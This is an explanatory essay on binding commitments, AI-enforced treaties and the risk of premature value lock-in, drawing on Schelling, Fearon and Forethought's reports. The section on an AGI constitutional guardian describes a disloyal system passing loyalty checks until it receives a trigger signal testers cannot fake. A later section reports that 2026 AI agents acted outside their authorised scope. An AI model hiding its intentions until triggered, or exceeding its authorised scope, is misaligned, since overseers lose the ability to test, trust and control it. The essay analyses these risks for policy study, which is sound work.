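# Binding commitments and premature value lock-in

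## What binding commitments are and how they could fix values too early

A binding commitment is a promise that its maker cannot later break, or would lose more than they gained by breaking. People have used contracts, deposits, hostages and inspected treaties to make promises binding, with uneven success. Economists and political scientists have studied such commitments since the 1950s because so much cooperation fails without them. Advanced AI systems that carry out the terms of an agreement might hold rivals to it for far longer than any court or government has managed. That could prevent wars and wasteful races, but it could also fix the values and settlements of one moment in history before anyone had found the mistakes in them.

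### The commitment problem

Two hypothetical rival powers, North and East, are each developing a technology that could give it the upper hand. Each can hold back or race. If both race, they end up about where they started, but poorer and in more danger. The economist Schelling (1956) used a game with this structure in *An Essay on Bargaining* to show what promises are for. The payoffs below are invented, with North's first in each cell.

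| | East holds back | East races |
|---|---|---|
| **North holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **North races** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If East holds back, North gets 3 by holding back and 4 by racing. If East races, North gets 0 by holding back and 1 by racing. North therefore does better by racing whatever East does, and the same is true for East. So both race and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by holding back. Even sincere promises to hold back don't solve this, because each side would still gain by breaking them.

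Now suppose that a device imposes a penalty of 5 on any party that races. Racing then yields −1 instead of 4, and −4 instead of 1. Holding back becomes the better choice whatever the other side does, so both powers get 3 and neither incurs the penalty. Any penalty above 1 would have the same effect. A legal, institutional or technical device of this kind is a commitment technology if it also lets the other side verify that the commitment binds. Schelling noted that textbooks list the "right" to be sued among a corporation's privileges. Although nobody wants to be sued, a firm that can't be sued will have trouble borrowing money or signing a contract.

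In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) applied the problem to international politics. Because war is destructive, there should always be some division of the disputed goods that both sides prefer to fighting. For example, if each side has an even chance of winning and would lose the equivalent of a tenth of the prize by fighting, both would prefer any split that gives one side between 40 and 60 per cent. Fearon found two convincing explanations for why rational states still fight. They may miss the bargain because they hide or misstate their strength and resolve. Or they may see the bargain but be unable to trust each other to keep it, because at least one of them would have an incentive to renege. He called the second a commitment problem. He thought a third explanation, that some disputed things, such as a throne, cannot be divided, was weaker. Powell (2006) later argued that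 such cases are really commitment problems as well. A commitment technology does not by itself solve the problem of hidden strength, so even a perfect one would not prevent some wars.

Fearon gives the example of two gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back at no risk, but prefers mutual peace to a gunfight. Without a sheriff, neither can credibly promise to leave the other alone. Schelling had suggested splitting a large exchange into small ones, which works only if each side can survive a betrayal. For example, two people who each promise a million dollars to the Red Cross on condition that the other pays can do it in instalments, so that neither ever risks more than one instalment. This doesn't help the gunslingers, because a single betrayal can be fatal.

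The same thing can happen to states when attacking first gives an advantage. If each side would still lose the equivalent of a tenth of the prize by fighting, and whoever attacks first wins 65 per cent of the time, each side needs more than 55 per cent of the prize to prefer peace to a surprise attack, and no division can give both that much.

Shifts in power cause a subtler version, the one closest to a race for advanced AI. Suppose two states dispute something that yields a value of 1 every year for ever, and each counts next year's value at nine-tenths of this year's, so the whole stream is worth 10 today. Each side loses 1 by fighting, and the winner takes everything from then on. The rising state would win a war today with probability 0.4, and from next year with probability 0.7. If they fight now, the declining state can expect 5 and the rising state 3. A permanent split of 55 to 45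 in the declining state's favour would give them 5.5 and 4.5, which is better for both. But next year the rising state will be strong enough to demand 80 per cent, and it cannot bind itself not to. Even if it gave up the entire first year's value, peace would be worth only 2.8 to the declining state, compared with 5 from war. So the declining state attacks, even though neither side has misunderstood the other's motives. In Fearon's account, it fights to avoid the peace it would have to accept, not because it expects a later invasion.

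Fearon thought that fear of Russia's growing strength made German leaders readier to risk war in 1914, but that such fears usually work alongside other causes. AI could shift power much more than anything in his examples did. In the extreme case, one party could gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to impose its will on all others. In *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026), written for the research organisation Forethought, Fin Moorhouse notes that sanctions and a damaged reputation would hardly deter a state that could win such an advantage by breaking its word. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* applies Fearon's argument to AI and concludes that commitment problems contribute to a significant risk of pre-emptive war before any state develops superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability.

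### From a kept promise to lock-in

With their device in place, North and East get 3 each. Ten years later, both learn that holding back was a mistake. The danger they feared was imaginary and the technology would have cured diseases, so mutual restraint is really worth only 0.5 to each of them, while going ahead together would be worth 1 each. Both want to go ahead, but the device would still deduct 5, leaving each with −4, so they stay at 0.5. The penalty applies to correcting a mistake as well as to cheating, since both involve doing what the agreement forbids. A penalty large enough to prevent cheating will therefore also prevent correction, unless somebody has the power to waive it.

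That was a mistake about facts, and the parties noticed it. Mistakes about values are worse, because the people who make them usually feel no discomfort. If two slave-trading empires in 1750 had had the means to bind each other permanently, they might have agreed to return escaped slaves and considered it sensible diplomacy.

The usual name for the general danger is lock-in. In Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman define a feature of the long-run future as locked in at a given time if there was notable uncertainty about it beforehand and a much smaller set of possibilities has any real probability afterwards. The probabilities are those of an imaginary observer who has watched millions of civilisations like ours and knows far more than we do, so a society can lock something in without realising it.

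They are especially concerned about global value lock-in. This happens when powerful actors, who might have ended up adopting many different values, all come to hold values from a much smaller subset, and it is very unlikely that any of them will ever adopt values from outside it. They include lock-in that isn't permanent but lasts at least millions of years and substantially affects how valuable the future is.

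On this definition, lock-in can be good, bad or indifferent. Human extinction and a lasting guarantee of basic rights both count. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman acknowledge one drawback of their definition. It treats a rash decision to freeze one person's current best guess the same as the settled view of a society that has reflected for a long time and remains open to changing its mind, if neither will in fact change. The word "premature" is needed to distinguish these cases. Lock-in is premature when it comes before the parties have had a fair chance to find and correct their mistakes about values.

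William MacAskill, a philosopher, calls this the best definition he knows but prefers another term. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), he objects that "lock-in" suggests a state that society cannot escape, which does not fit some of the central cases. A ruling group might shape society in a certain way indefinitely, even though it could change its mind at any time. A feature also doesn't have to stay the same to have a lasting effect. If either the United States or China became dominant after the arrival of superintelligence, its system of government might change a great deal over the centuries, but which country had become dominant could still affect how well the future went. By persistent path-dependence, MacAskill means effects that could easily have failed to occur, that last for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's lifetime, and that change what one should expect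 the future to be worth. There is no sharp line between lock-in and milder forms of the same thing. A right to amend an agreement therefore offers little protection if nobody with power will ever want to use it.

### Leaving alone and changing together

North and East are stuck at 0.5 only if nobody can release them from the charge. Schelling described a promise as a commitment to the other party in the bargain, who can release the promiser from it. A threat or a declared final offer loses its force if the opponent can cancel it, so whoever makes one is, in effect, committed to a third party. Schelling imagines a man who values a house at $20,000 and makes an enforceable bet that he will pay no more than $16,000 for it, or else forfeit $5,000. The seller now seems to have no choice, but can offer the holder of the bet a modest sum to release the buyer, and then reopen the negotiation. The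 bet binds firmly only if its holder is out of reach or belongs to the kind of institution that depends on a reputation for never renegotiating.

Agreements can bind their parties in two ways that are easily confused. An agreement may rule out unilateral exit, so that neither party can leave or change it without the other's consent. It may also rule out joint revision, so that the parties cannot change it even if both agree. Treaties between states are usually much less binding than that. Helfer observes in *Terminating Treaties* that exit provisions let one member alone or all the parties together end their obligations, and under the general law of treaties the parties can always end a treaty if all of them consent. An AI system that enforced a treaty and answered to none of its signatories could prevent them from ending it even by unanimous consent.

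Cooperation requires a ban on unilateral exit, or at least a penalty for it. All of North and East's gains came from preventing either one from racing while the other held back. The gains didn't depend on preventing the two from later agreeing openly to do something else. Similarly, the rival of Fearon's rising state wants protection from that state's demands, but doesn't need protection from changes the rival freely accepts.

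People disagree about whether cooperation ever requires barring the parties from revising their agreement together, but there are good reasons to think it sometimes might. Many agreements rely on punishments that hurt both sides. Once a breach has happened, punishment can no longer prevent it, and, as Schelling saw, both parties then have an interest in calling off the punishment. If they can agree to do so, a party thinking of cheating may count on that in advance. Consent to a revision can also be coerced, since a power that has grown much stronger since the signing may get its partner to accept new terms through the same pressure the treaty was meant to prevent.

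The opposite worry is that joint revision fails even where the text allows it. Schelling describes parties who both want to undo a commitment but cannot, because each way of undoing it leads to a different outcome and they disagree on which to choose.

People sometimes give up the ability to change a commitment together only because they lack a more precise way to bind themselves. For example, two countries that want to keep an island out of military use, but cannot trust each other's word, may have to wreck it. They only needed to stop either country from using the island alone, but wrecking it also prevents them from later agreeing to use it.

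### What an agreement can freeze

An agreement can freeze a division of resources, a set of rules, or the values of the parties themselves. Dividing resources seems to require the least agreement, because two powers can split territory or future wealth without agreeing about anything else. MacAskill gives an extreme case in which holding a star system turns out to be far easier than conquering one, so whoever gets it in the first allocation, whether by auction or finders keepers, could keep it indefinitely. Rules, such as a ban on a class of weapons or a constitution, go further because they govern conduct and may have to cover situations that nobody foresaw. Freezing values means fixing the future goals of people or of the AI systems that act for them. MacAskill suggests that future people may be able to edit their own beliefs and preferences directly, and that a religious zealot might choose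 to be certain of their faith whatever the evidence.

A commitment that divides resources can also fix values, because it determines who will be rich enough to shape what comes next. That may include the preferences of new minds, most of which MacAskill expects to be AI systems that somebody designed. A division fixes more when it leaves the resources with fewer owners. A single ruler need never hear an opposing argument, while even two rival owners can watch each other's experiments.

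Rules can also lock in values more gradually. MacAskill imagines a world government whose leaders can be confident of staying in power for only ten years. They use the ten years to secure another twenty, and the twenty to secure forty. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity", and thinks that a worldwide commitment to some minimal moral norms could lead to much fuller lock-in by similar steps. This is a conjecture, and his historical example, the liberal values that the founders of the United States wrote into its Constitution, is evidence both for and against it, since he says that those values survived but in modified form. *AGI and Lock-in* describes a more direct path. An institution determined to keep its original values could shield its AI systems from any line of thought that might change those values. In the extreme, this could halt progress in philosophy, so that a rule about how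 to govern would also limit what anyone could learn about right and wrong.

Frozen values, in turn, keep everything else frozen. If the parties to a treaty have fixed their own preferences in its favour, they will never both want to use the clause that lets them revise it together, even if that clause remains in force for ever. For this reason, a frozen division is usually the least dangerous of the three and frozen values the most, even where the formal terms are equally strict.

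There are four main views on how to handle binding commitments. Some people would make them early, because certain deals that benefit both sides are possible only while neither knows who will come out ahead. Others would delay consequential or long-lasting agreements until people know much more about the world that advanced AI creates and have had time to reflect on what they value. A third group would deliberately entrench present values, starting with basic human rights, arguing that unprotected values may give way to worse ones. A fourth would make commitments that no party can abandon alone but that can be revised in a few agreed ways, such as through democratic votes or further moral reflection.

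## How AI could enforce agreements indefinitely

All four views assume that a device like North and East's could exist and keep working for a very long time. No treaty has ever had such a device to enforce it. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* gives the most detailed account of how AI could provide one, starting from the simpler case of a single power with no rivals left to bargain with.

### A constitution with an AI guardian

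Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman assume somebody has built artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which they mean AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any given human. MacAskill restates their argument in four steps. A dominant power, such as a country, company, alliance or world government, wants to keep a constitution in force indefinitely. It aligns an AGI to the constitution, gives it the means of enforcement, stores copies of it, and uses the original AGI to check its successors.

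Aligning the AGI means designing it to understand the constitution and to have the goal of enforcing it. Nobody can do this reliably yet, but Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that lock-in requires solving only a relatively easy version of the problem. Human-level AI would be enough, so nobody would have to control a superintelligence. A dominant power could ban AI that it didn't trust. Its own systems then wouldn't have to keep up with faster or cheaper ones, and it could take a long time to study how its systems work. The alignment needn't be perfect either. An AI that enforces a ban on weapons of mass destruction can misjudge a few borderline cases, as long as it stops every flagrant violation and rarely interferes with ordinary life.

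The AGI could then run the country directly. Alternatively, the dominant power could design all its military and police AI to obey the constitution, refer disputes to the AGI, and prevent anyone from building armed systems loyal to something else. A ruler who does this no longer depends on soldiers and officials who might refuse an order. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman estimate the cost of the most extreme form of control, an AI assigned to watch each person. In 2022, renting eight advanced chips cost about $10 an hour, and together they probably had about as much computing power as a human brain, or more. There weren't nearly enough chips to watch everybody, but the three researchers expect AI to make societies much richer and computing much cheaper. They also suspect that far less surveillance would be enough, since the institution would mainly have to stop people from acquiring hugely destructive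 weapons or escaping into space to build a rival.

The third step is possible because an AGI consists of neural weights, which are numbers set during training that a computer can copy exactly. In a comment on the 2022 forum post that announced the report, Trammell asked how much redundancy it would take to preserve data for a billion years, and Finnveden calculated an answer. At the error rate he assumed for ordinary computer memory, a single bit has only a 0.4 per cent chance of surviving that long. If the computer stores each bit five times and resets all five copies to the majority value once a day, an error becomes permanent only if three of the five flip on the same day. A petabyte (a million gigabytes) would then have a 99.99 per cent chance of surviving without an error. Keeping five such stores in different parts of the world would guard against earthquakes and careless deletion,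 and would take 25 times the original space in total. Trammell wondered whether a society that used so much of its storage for backups would lose out to less careful rivals. Finnveden replied that only a few crucial files would need this treatment, such as the minds of the main decision-makers. His calculation assumes a working civilisation that can replace worn-out hardware.

A perfectly copied AGI could still change its behaviour, because it has to learn about the world to do its work, and learning might change its values. Human values seem to be closely connected to everything else people know, and an AGI's could be too. The dominant power therefore keeps an untouched original and reloads it to check that later versions still follow the constitution. MacAskill compares this to summoning the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to interpret the United States Constitution, instead of leaving that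 to the Supreme Court.

Stored copies of the original mind would need a long briefing before they could rule on modern questions, and whoever briefed them could influence the answer. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest reloading several copies, giving each the evidence and arguments in a different order, and comparing their verdicts. If the verdict depends on the order, something has probably gone wrong. Copies that know less can also question copies that know more, and report if the better-informed ones want something the original would never have accepted. If the copies cannot settle a disagreement, the institution could still avoid exposing its AI systems to the subject.

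The three acknowledge that a disloyal system could pass these checks by behaving well until it receives a signal that the testers cannot fake, such as the factors of a number too large for them to factorise. The three propose supervising the system whenever it receives such an input, or using interpretability to look for bad intentions in its internal computations. Interpretability is nearly essential when two powers distrust each other, whereas a single power guarding its own constitution can use it as a backup.

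### A treaty between two states

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman speculate that the technology behind lock-in could also help rivals cooperate. Groups with different values could agree on a compromise, jointly design AI systems to represent it, and give those systems enough military power to enforce it. MacAskill describes the version for two countries, North and East. Each goes through the same four steps, with a treaty in place of the constitution. If East's leaders later order an attack that the treaty forbids, East's own armed systems refuse, so North doesn't have to punish East or threaten to.

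For this to work, the two countries need a verifiable agreement that all military and police AI and robots in both countries are aligned with the treaty. A single dominant power doesn't need one, because it can inspect its own machines whenever it likes. North has to establish that the systems East shows it are loyal to the treaty and that East has no others. Even a perfect inspection of every declared system would give North little assurance if East could be hiding a second army. But East has good reason to keep inspectors out, because in a war North could use any weakness they had found in East's military AI.

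MacAskill thinks verification would be possible, at least in principle, if interpretability advanced enough for people to understand an AGI's weights clearly. He expects both sides would want some treaties of this kind, though not necessarily permanent ones, to avoid the waste of war and economic conflict.

The handover would itself be a commitment problem. If North's forces start obeying the treaty on Monday and East's on Tuesday, East has a day to attack an opponent that may not be free to strike first. The two could hand over their forces in instalments, like Schelling's donors, provided no single step left either side vulnerable to a fatal attack.

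### Other ways to hold two powers to a deal

In his 2026 essay on early agreements, Moorhouse considers several other devices, some of which require much less of AI. The most familiar is balanced growth with retaliation. Two powers agree to expand in proportion to each other, and each retaliates if the other grows too fast or tries to take more than its share. He lists three conditions for this: each side can observe the other's resources and capabilities well enough, no single betrayal can be decisive, and both care enough about future cooperation.

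North and East's game shows why he needs all three. Suppose they play it every year, and each counts next year's payoff as a fraction *d* of this year's. Holding back for ever is worth 3/(1 − *d*) to North. Cheating for a year and then racing for ever is worth 4 + *d*/(1 − *d*). Holding back is at least as good if *d* is one-third or more, so even rather impatient powers would keep the deal. If North can cheat for *k* years before East finds out, the condition becomes *d*ᵏ ≥ 1/3. At *d* = 0.9, the deal survives if East always discovers cheating within ten years, but not if it takes eleven. And if a year of cheating would give North a decisive strategic advantage, worth 4 every year from then on, North does better by cheating however patient it is, because it gets 4 every year instead of 3.

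The arms control treaties between the United States and the Soviet Union worked on roughly this principle, and each side used satellites and on-site inspections to monitor the other. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty also limited defences, since a country that cannot shield itself from retaliation has less to gain by cheating. Moorhouse suggests that rivals in AI might likewise each keep a way to disable the other's systems. His main worry is that the technology for a decisive breakaway might be fairly easy to build up in secret, in which case the first two conditions would both fail.

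Schelling saw that when a punishment hurts both sides, the victim of a violation may prefer to call it off. Self-commitment devices would address this weakness, because each side could hand the decision to AI systems that retaliate regardless. Moorhouse's precedent is the Soviet "Dead Hand", which was meant to ensure a nuclear response even if the country's leaders were dead. An AI version could be far less crude and answer a small violation with a small penalty. A power could also bind itself more directly by giving an AI system the means to damage the power's own assets if the power breaks the deal.

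North must then verify that East's device does what East claims. Moorhouse points out that this moves the observation problem from East's conduct to East's device. Counting missiles or data centres is hard enough, but North would now have to understand a piece of software well enough to know that it will punish East's violations as well as North's. False alarms are another danger, because if the owner can't call off the device after a real betrayal, they can't call it off after a misunderstanding either.

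The United States and China could jointly build an impartial military, strong enough to deter either of them and run by AI systems bound to the terms of their deal. The two countries would then have one crucial system to inspect instead of two. States have never had a world police force like this, partly because any force strong enough to do the job would be the most valuable thing in the world to capture. Moorhouse thinks AI could change this, because the two powers could design the enforcer's motivations together and make them hard to tamper with and easy to check. Each power would still have to make sure the other wasn't secretly building forces to match the enforcer's. And if the designers got its motivations wrong, both countries would face an army built to be too strong for them to resist.

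The last device is a gradual merger. The two powers centralise functions that both perform, so that each becomes more dependent on the other. European states did this with trade policy, competition rules and, for some of them, a currency, partly to make war between them unthinkable. Moorhouse also cites a proposal by Goldstein and Salib for rival powers to develop frontier AI together. A merger would not require anyone to interpret an AI system's internal workings, but each side would have to notice if the other began quietly rebuilding what it had given up. A merger is also slow, and it makes leaving harder without ruling it out, as Britain showed when it left the European Union after 47 years of membership.

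The devices can reinforce one another, and Moorhouse is more hopeful than not that some combination could work, though he says he is fairly unsure. He also mentions that expiry dates could reduce what the devices have to do. He has doubts partly because the deals that interest him most have to be made early, when the means of monitoring and enforcing them are least tested, and because leaders may find the most promising ones too strange to trust.

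### Doubts about whether it would last

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that extremely stable institutions are technologically feasible, but say little about whether anyone would build them. They do not think such institutions would necessarily be possible as soon as AGI arrives. They consider their arguments about preserving information and resisting outside threats solid, but are less sure that AI systems would stay aligned, because they cannot identify and exclude every possible source of drift. They are most confident about stability for millions of years on Earth, since a society could achieve that by giving up growth and new technology. More tentatively, they think a society that lasts a trillion years is more likely than not to be possible if no aliens interfere, and they regard a probability of at least 20 per cent as fairly robust.

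For treaties, the most important qualification is that the argument about resisting threats assumes an institution with uncontested military and economic dominance, which two rivals with separate armies don't have. MacAskill's treaty would have that dominance only once every armed system on both sides obeyed it and no third country could challenge the pair. The argument therefore gives stronger support to the claim that a treaty could last once it was fully in place than to the claim that rivals could put it in place.

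Karnofsky (2021), in *Weak point in "most important century"*, takes lock-in seriously but lists it among the weakest parts of his own case that this century could be the most important in history. He asks why past rulers failed to keep things as they were, and finds that technology could remove most of the reasons. Digital people, meaning minds that run on computers, need not age or die, so one generation would not have to replace another. Governments could monitor far more of what went on, and natural disasters would matter less. Competition between societies is the exception, because however advanced they become, societies can still attack each other or negotiate under the threat of attack.

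Karnofsky sees three ways military competition could end. The first country to develop advanced AI might become too powerful to challenge. Settlements in space might prove much easier to defend than to attack. Or the major powers might divide up the galaxy and commit, perhaps enforceably, never to encroach on one another. Because an enforceable treaty is one of the ways the competition could end, nobody can explain why the treaty would hold by assuming the competition is already over. Rivals would have to get through the most dangerous period with whatever enforcement they had at the time.

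The economist Robin Hanson doubts even the parts of the argument that Karnofsky accepts. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (2022), a response to MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future*, he argues that immortality doesn't give a system stable values or control of the world. Firms, clubs, cities and nations can last indefinitely, but their values often change greatly. Software doesn't age either, but it also changes and "consistently rots". Immortals could keep competing with each other for ever. Hanson thinks MacAskill's argument requires a single AI system to rapidly outstrip everyone else, which he considers unlikely. Even if that happened, he expects competition from other civilisations in space in roughly a billion years.

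His examples are good evidence that things which don't die can still change, but weaker evidence that a system built to resist change would. Nations change partly because their citizens do, and no nation has been able to reload its founders and ask them whether it has strayed. Software is a closer parallel. An old program often stops working properly because everything around it has changed, even if every bit is intact, and an AI enforcer with a frozen understanding of a treaty could have the same problem. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman ask how anyone could tell drift from an appropriate response to new facts. They answer that it depends on the goal, which is of limited help to two countries that may have signed the treaty with different goals in mind.

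Wei Dai raised a more pointed objection in the comments on the forum post. He imagines a civilisation that has locked in the goal of maximising pleasure. One of its AI systems finds a seemingly convincing argument for a design that produces pleasure twice as efficiently, but the argument exploits a flaw in the system's reasoning, and the new design actually produces something else. If every AI system in the civilisation has the same flaw, a majority vote won't help. Copying protects against random errors but reproduces any mistake that was there from the start. A vote would also fail to correct an enforcer whose copies all misread a treaty in the same way.

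Finnveden broadly agreed that a civilisation that keeps thinking about its values cannot be sure its thinking is sound, though he guessed that a competent and open-minded one would probably get things right in the end. He said a civilisation that cared only about stability could be "unreasonably conservative" and let none of its AI systems do anything resembling ethics or philosophy, though this seemed to him a bad idea. Wei Dai doubted that anyone could separate philosophy from technology so neatly, because using a new technology safely often raises philosophical questions. He also thought it more useful to ask how much value lock-in would destroy than whether it is feasible, since feasibility matters little if the only way to lock something in destroys 99 per cent of the future's potential value. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman don't estimate that loss, so whether stability would be worth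 having remains an open question.

Another commenter, Michael Plant, noticed a tension between the report's claim and the common warning that people won't manage to align AI at all. Finnveden replied that the two are compatible because alignment may be solvable with enough time and effort, and people may still fail to solve it before they need it. The report adds that failure would likely lead to a world run by misaligned AI systems, so a failed attempt at an AI-enforced treaty might not leave the parties where they started.

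### What inspectors could verify in 2026

Research on verifying AI agreements has concentrated on finding out who is using large numbers of AI chips and for what, a more modest task than checking an enforcer's loyalties. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides this task into the same two parts that North would face with East's army. Inspectors must check that the owner has described the declared uses of the chips accurately and that there are no undeclared ones.

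Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent ways to verify that states are complying with an agreement. Three are technical methods, which use security features built into chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things such as power use. The other three rely on people, through whistleblower protection, staff interviews and ordinary espionage. A full version of any one of the six could verify compliance, so a state would have to get past all of them to cheat undetected. The researchers found a plausible solution to every practical problem they identified, but many of the technologies don't exist yet or haven't faced serious attempts to defeat them. Until research advances substantially, states could probably get around the technical methods. The human methods are closer to ready, though nobody knows how well they would work against a determined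 government. The working paper, which had not been formally peer reviewed, draws on existing research, 18 expert interviews and the team's own analysis.

Even complete success would not be enough for an AI-enforced treaty. The paper covers projects that use thousands of chips for months at a time, whereas an army of robots could run on small numbers of chips scattered across a country. The methods that rely on people would also lose much of their value if AI took over military work, because an automated factory would have no human workers to act as whistleblowers. Most importantly, the methods are designed to establish which models, data and code a country is using, so that inspectors can test them. Baker and colleagues leave open whether passing a given test would show that a system was safe.

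Certifying an enforcer's goals would require much better interpretability. *AGI and Lock-in* cites a team at OpenAI that, after a lot of work, came to understand a small part of one neural network in detail. The paper expresses hope that AI itself could do the same for entire systems, and judges it more likely than not that a developer willing to spend heavily could eventually build a highly transparent AGI. No developer has yet shown that it can read a frontier system's goals from its weights reliably enough for a rival state to rely on the result for its security. In 2026, AI agents from leading developers acted outside the scope their developers had authorised, so even a country that built its own enforcer would have reason to worry about what it might do.

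There are many plans for simpler agreements. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals that set out verification or enforcement measures in substantial detail, and cites one source that lists up to a hundred policies. Putting these plans into practice is difficult. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with commentary, describes research on verification as "nascent". Until remote monitoring matures, it expects countries would probably have to accept inspectors permanently on site or switch their chips off. It also warns that monitoring becomes harder the longer AI advances before an agreement takes effect.

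Controlling chips would not be enough to halt progress, because better data and algorithms allow people to do more with the chips they have. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) therefore looks at how governments might check that nobody is doing forbidden research. Researchers need computing power to test their ideas, and only a few people can currently advance the frontier, so inspectors could monitor both. But the paper predicts that AI will automate research, and a country with automated researchers would no longer need those few people.

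Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models how this kind of pressure could wear down a pause in frontier AI. Two countries can sustain the pause if the monitoring needed to deter a secret breakout costs no more than either gains from cooperating. That becomes harder over time, because computing power keeps growing while the permitted frontier stands still. Suppose a secret project would need twelve months to reach the frontier, and the other side needs four months to detect it and respond. If the cheat's computing power doubles every year and the work speeds up to match, then after two years the project takes only three months, and the response comes too late. In Gan's calibration, verified safety research by both sides keeps the agreement viable until month 25.5, and halving the cost of monitoring keeps it viable until month 31.8, so enforcement that is adequate at signing may not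 stay adequate for three years. The exact dates depend on the model's assumptions, but the mechanism would threaten any agreement that freezes AI capabilities and lets computing power grow.

The agreements that governments and companies have made are much weaker than any of these proposals. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six American technology companies signed an accord on internal controls and outside auditors for advanced AI. Trump called it morally binding, but NDTV Profit reported that it is voluntary and legally unenforceable. A few days earlier, the United States and China had agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and a dialogue on "super intelligence", Axios reported. Another exchange is due by November, but neither country has accepted a limit on its AI development that the other could verify or enforce.

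## The case for binding early

Some deals are possible only while the outcome is uncertain. A homeowner and an insurer can both gain from a policy against lightning, but not after lightning has burned the house down. Moorhouse argues for early agreements on this basis in his 2026 essay for Forethought. He warns that some of the best deals will be gone if people wait until after an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI rapidly speeds up its own improvement. In a shorter version, Forethought's *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?*, he says that people will make such deals "early, or never".

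Economists call the underlying principle the Hirshleifer effect. Hatchondo (2005) gives the standard illustration in *The Value of Information with Heterogeneous Agents and Partially Revealing Prices*. Two people face an uncertain event that would leave one better off and the other worse off. They will share the risk if they can trade before anyone knows the outcome, but once they know it, the lucky one has no reason to share. People sometimes avoid information for this reason. Hatchondo cites a survey of people whose relatives had a hereditary form of breast and ovarian cancer, in which 57 per cent turned down a free genetic test. One reason they gave was that they might lose their health insurance.

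### Deals about shares, size and morality

Moorhouse discusses deals about how people will divide future resources, how many resources there will be, and which moral views are correct. None of these deals requires the parties to disagree about the odds.

A deal to divide resources works like mutual insurance. Suppose a coin toss will give one person 100 units of wealth and another 25, and each values wealth by its square root. The toss is worth 7.5 to each, the average of 10 and 5. If they agree to pool their wealth and split it equally, each gets 62.5 units whatever happens, which is worth about 7.9. The United States and China could likewise agree to divide future resources while neither knows which of them would otherwise take everything.

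In a deal about size, both parties will have the same amount, but neither knows how much. For example, governments might one day auction sunlight or distant stars to private owners. Annie and Bob will each have 100 units if that happens and 10 if it doesn't, and the two outcomes are equally likely. Annie cares only about her average, which is 55. Bob is more cautious and would accept a guaranteed 31.6 units instead of the gamble. So he promises Annie 30 units if the auction goes ahead, and she promises him 8 if it doesn't. The deal raises Annie's average to 66, and Bob now values his position as much as a guaranteed 35.5 units.

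Deals about morality let people stake resources on what later reflection will show. Ava thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a totalist view is correct, meaning that the best future is the one with the greatest sum of wellbeing. If it is, she thinks each unit of resources will do 100 times as much good. Ben values a unit the same either way. Each will have 50 units. Ben promises Ava all of his if reflection supports the totalist view, and she promises him 6 of hers if it doesn't. The number of units Ben can expect rises slightly, from 50 to 50.4, while the good that Ava expects to do almost doubles, from 545 to about 1,040.

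Somebody has to decide whether the totalist view has won. Moorhouse suggests using an AI system that both parties trust. Once it had passed tests of fairness and rigour, it would answer a question they had worded together, on an agreed date. He accepts that they would have to negotiate which system to use and how to word the question. The arbiter could also be wrong, and the deal would then move resources to the person who will do less good with them.

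The gains from moral deals are also limited. If Ava can trade only with Ben, she can at most double her holdings in the case she cares about. In a large market of people who don't share her concern, she could sell everything she would own in the other case. That would multiply her expected impact by *m*/(*qm* + 1 − *q*), where *q* is the probability of the case she cares about and *m* is how many times more good the same resources do in that case than in the other. With Ava's numbers, the multiplier is about 9.2. The multiplier can't exceed 1/*q*, which here is 10, however large *m* is.

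Private deals like these face a legal obstacle if governments give every citizen an equal claim to new resources. Most future wealth would then arrive as a windfall, and common-law courts generally won't enforce a promise to hand over income from a grant that doesn't exist yet. If governments auction the resources instead, people can stake money they already have, because more money will buy more stars. Radio spectrum auctions are a precedent. People treated the idea as a joke when it was first seriously proposed, but the first American auction raised more than $600 million. Moorhouse thinks a deal between great powers has the most to offer but is the hardest to achieve.

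### Two rivals and one prize

Moorhouse's model of that deal has two powers, which we can again call North and East. Each has 10 units of resources today. Without a deal, one will win a decisive strategic advantage and end up with 10,000 units, and the other will be left with 1. Both agree that North's chance of winning is *p*.

Each side's utility, the measure of how much it values an outcome, is the base-10 logarithm of its resources, so every tenfold increase in resources adds the same amount of utility. One unit has a utility of 0, 100 units have a utility of 2, and 10,000 units have a utility of 4. At even odds, racing therefore has an average utility of 2, which makes its certainty equivalent, the guaranteed amount a side would value as much as the gamble, 100 units. An even split would give each side 5,000 units, fifty times as much.

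For any *p*, North's certainty equivalent is 10^(4*p*) and East's is 10^(4(1 − *p*)). Once each has received that much, the rest of the 10,000 units is the surplus, which they can divide however they like:

S(*p*) = 10,000 − 10^(4*p*) − 10^(4(1 − *p*))

| North's chance of winning | Least North would accept | Least East would accept | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100 | 100 | 9,800 |
| 0.9 | 3,981 | 2.5 | 6,016 |
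| 0.95 | 6,310 | 1.6 | 3,689 |
| 0.99 | 9,120 | 1.1 | 879 |

(Moorhouse rounds the third surplus down to 3,688.) Some deal is possible as long as neither side is certain to win, but the terms become more lopsided as one side becomes more likely to win. Both sides would accept an even split for any *p* between about 0.08 and 0.92. At 0.99, North would insist on at least 91 per cent.

Moorhouse argues against the weaker side waiting in case its luck changes, because on average waiting can only reduce the surplus. If both sides reason well from the same information, today's *p* already reflects everything they know. News may push *p* up or down, but the average of its possible values tomorrow equals its value today (in mathematical terms, *p* is a martingale). The surplus is largest when *p* is 0.5 and falls more steeply the further *p* moves from there. Because this curve is concave, a move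 away from 0.5 loses more surplus than an equal move towards it gains.

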